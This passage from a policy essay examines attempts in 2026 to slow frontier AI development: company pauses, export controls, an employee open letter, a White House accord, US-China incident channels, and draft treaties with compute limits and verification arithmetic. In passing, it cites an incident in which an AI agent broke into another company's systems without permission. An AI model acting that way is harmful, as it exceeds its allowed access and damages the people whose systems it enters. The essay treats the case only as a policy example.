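These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company in a race can never stop. But both companies had their own reasons to stop, since a model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits. A company might not pause if the danger fell mainly on other people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk going first.

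The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when their safeguards were good enough. If Anthropic had offered to keep its own work paused for as long as OpenAI did, it would have had to take OpenAI's word that it was still pausing.

The American government had already used legal force that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls led to a suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The officials were using national security powers, which required no experience with chatbots or deepfakes. But export controls restrict who can receive a technology, not what its developer does with it internally, so they may delay products without slowing the race.

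### A letter, an essay and an accord

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories were worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" it.

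The letter doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A passage quoted by Reece (2026) argues that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The signatories want governments to build capacity before they need to act, but their argument leaves out present harms, and the tools they want built are for frontier AI itself. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request and would go somewhat further.

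In June, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). His September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety concerns.

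The first step, letting outside evaluators into AI companies, is the easiest to promise because evaluators alone don't slow anyone down. They could still give rivals more reason to believe in a later agreement to pause, by confirming from inside a company that it had paused. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s. Those inspectors have a legal right of access, whereas AI evaluators depend on the company's invitation, as the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in did.

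Competing companies that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, so the government would probably have to authorise the agreement.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported.

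The accord resembles the rules for company accounts. After the Enron fraud, Congress required listed companies in 2002 to have audit committees independent of management, and created the accounting oversight board that Arnold and Toner would copy for AI. The method has therefore long been used against an ordinary harm, though not one that AI caused. An accounting firm that approves false accounts can lose its licence, and an executive who knowingly certifies them can go to prison, but a developer that ignored its auditor under the accord would risk little more than embarrassment. The audits that Illinois requires by law are a firmer basis for slowing developers down.

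### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials began planning talks on AI in May, mainly because of shared security worries. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said then that the two countries wanted to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

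In November Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Gilad Abiri made a more ambitious suggestion in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

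Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance. Xi did say publicly that the two countries should work to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

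Trump also told NBC that he and China's leader favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026)). None of this was meant to slow the race. Three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The day after it, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent* (2026)).

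The officials' own exchange was due on 27 November (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). There seem to be no public reports that it took place.

The incident channel most clearly needs domestic institutions. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Ten days before the talks were due, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

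Triolo expects an alert if an AI agent gets into computer systems in either country without permission, which would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. That higher threshold would probably have missed the Hugging Face incident, just as California's frontier law did. Officials who had handled incident reports before would be more likely to notice this gap, but they could have gained that experience under a frontier law as easily as under a chatbot law.

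Incident reporting may also be the subject most acceptable to China. At a forum in Hong Kong, several Chinese experts rejected calls for a slowdown, days after Amodei and Altman published essays urging more caution. But one of the experts, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Reporting near misses doesn't slow the development of aircraft, so China could accept such a rule without accepting limits on its AI industry.

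### Treaties to stop superintelligence

Some people want a ban on developing superintelligence, which goes much further than guardrails. The Future of Life Institute's call for one had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported it. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns for such a ban, told Canadian parliamentarians that preventing superintelligence should come first, and that governments could then regulate less dangerous systems using lessons from other high-risk technologies (transcript on openparliament.ca). This reverses the order in the capacity argument.

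In 2023, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban training AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Countries would have to verify how much computing power each training run used, but the draft left the methods to later negotiations. It also proposed emergency plans, channels for governments to contact each other, and protection for whistleblowers.

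The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a more detailed draft agreement in 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier law. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

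A rough calculation shows why the draft covers such small groups of chips. Suppose an H100 carries out about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful training operations per second. Sixteen of them would need

10<sup>24</sup> / (16 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. Someone with an unregistered group of this size could therefore do little harm, at least with present training methods. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would need only about seven hours. Inspectors who visited once a month could easily miss a banned training run, so they would need continuous records of what the chips were doing.

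To verify the agreement, officials would therefore have to trace chips from the factories, look for hidden data centres and monitor how known ones are used. The research ban would be the hardest to check, because researchers can develop a better training method without a large data centre. Governments would have to rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

Malo Bourgon, the institute's head, says in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that a country might cheat because anyone who controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everybody else.

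### Where the tools came from

| Attempt | What it relies on | Where that mainly came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own monitoring and decisions | Frontier safety |
| Export controls on new models | Officials' judgments of capability, backed by legal penalties | National security |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools that governments have yet to build | Frontier safety |
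| Amodei's first step | Evaluators inside companies, by invitation | Frontier safety |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, without legal penalties | Similar to company accounting rules |
| US–China incident channel | Incident reports and staff in both countries | National security and frontier safety |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | The leaders' word | National security |
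| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | A computing limit, with verification still to be negotiated | Frontier safety and arms control |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Chip registers, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence | Arms control and frontier safety |

None of these attempts depended mainly on an institution built to govern AI's present harms. This is strong evidence that such institutions aren't needed to begin slowing the race, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't help, because most of the attempts are voluntary, unfinished or only proposals. The one backed by legal penalties restricted the release of models.

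### Whether only rivals can change the incentives

Supporters of the root-cause argument can reply that none of these institutions matters until the competitors agree to slow down, because no competitor wants to slow down alone. An opinion article in the Financial Express raises the same concern but proposes a law that applies the same rules to every frontier developer. Such a law would let American companies slow down together without an agreement from any foreign government.

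The reply is more persuasive about competition between states. Bessent says America "must stay ahead", and Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

How persuasive this argument is depends on the size of America's lead. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, the United States could slow down somewhat on its own and still be ahead. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far ahead can take more safety precautions without losing the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a unilateral slowdown would be riskier, and China would have less reason to accept a limit that preserved America's lead.

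A national law and an international agreement could also reinforce each other. American negotiators could hardly promise to limit training if no American law let the government stop a company from exceeding the limit.

### Whether inexperienced states could enforce an agreement

The opposite reply is that rivals can sign whatever they like, but states that have never governed AI couldn't enforce it. To see what enforcement would take, suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats without being caught and loses *L* if it is caught, and inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*. The country does better by complying if

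*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a country would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheating to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, as it might be for a country that expected to control a superintelligence, they need to catch more than 90%.

Inspectors also need skill to avoid false accusations, which could destroy an agreement between countries that already distrust each other. Suppose every country complies, but inspectors examine 20 data centres a year and wrongly report a violation in 5% of inspections. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year is then 64%. If practice reduces their error rate to 0.5%, the chance falls to about 10%.

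The inspectors would have to practise on something similar to what they will later inspect, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway, and had several years of experience before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors a much larger job. That experience was with reactors and nuclear material, not injuries from hospital X-ray machines. By the same reasoning, someone preparing to verify limits on AI training should start by monitoring ordinary data centres. Auditing companion chatbots would teach them little about where chips are or how they are being used.

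*Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock, also favours building capacity directly. It argues that regulatory institutions take a long time to build, so governments that wait until AI's risks are obvious will probably be too late. It recommends secure ways for companies to report what their models can do, protection for whistleblowers, government testing before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. It claims that these measures would burden companies very little and could help in many scenarios. A government could adopt all of them without a law on deepfakes or chatbots, though such a law might make it easier to win the necessary votes.

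Laws on present harms could help more by giving regulators legal authority, which Britain's institute still lacks despite its technical skill. An agency that can already demand documents from AI companies and fine them for lying would be a useful partner for an international inspectorate, whatever it was first set up to regulate.

China's government has more experience of examining AI products before release than the American federal government. Since 2022 it has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, and since 2023 it has required many generative AI services to undergo a security assessment before they open to the public. Beijing adopted these rules partly to control what people can read, which is a poor model for other countries. But the experience might make it easier for China than for the United States to carry out an agreement on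 testing.

That advantage would shrink if the agreement limited training. The registrations and assessments cover services that companies offer to the public, so regulators learn little from them about a model that a developer keeps for its own research. A limit on training would also require people who can count chips and read a data centre's records, and few chatbot regulators in either country are likely to have those skills. Experience with present harms could make the agreement work better if the two governments start with incident reports or tests before release.
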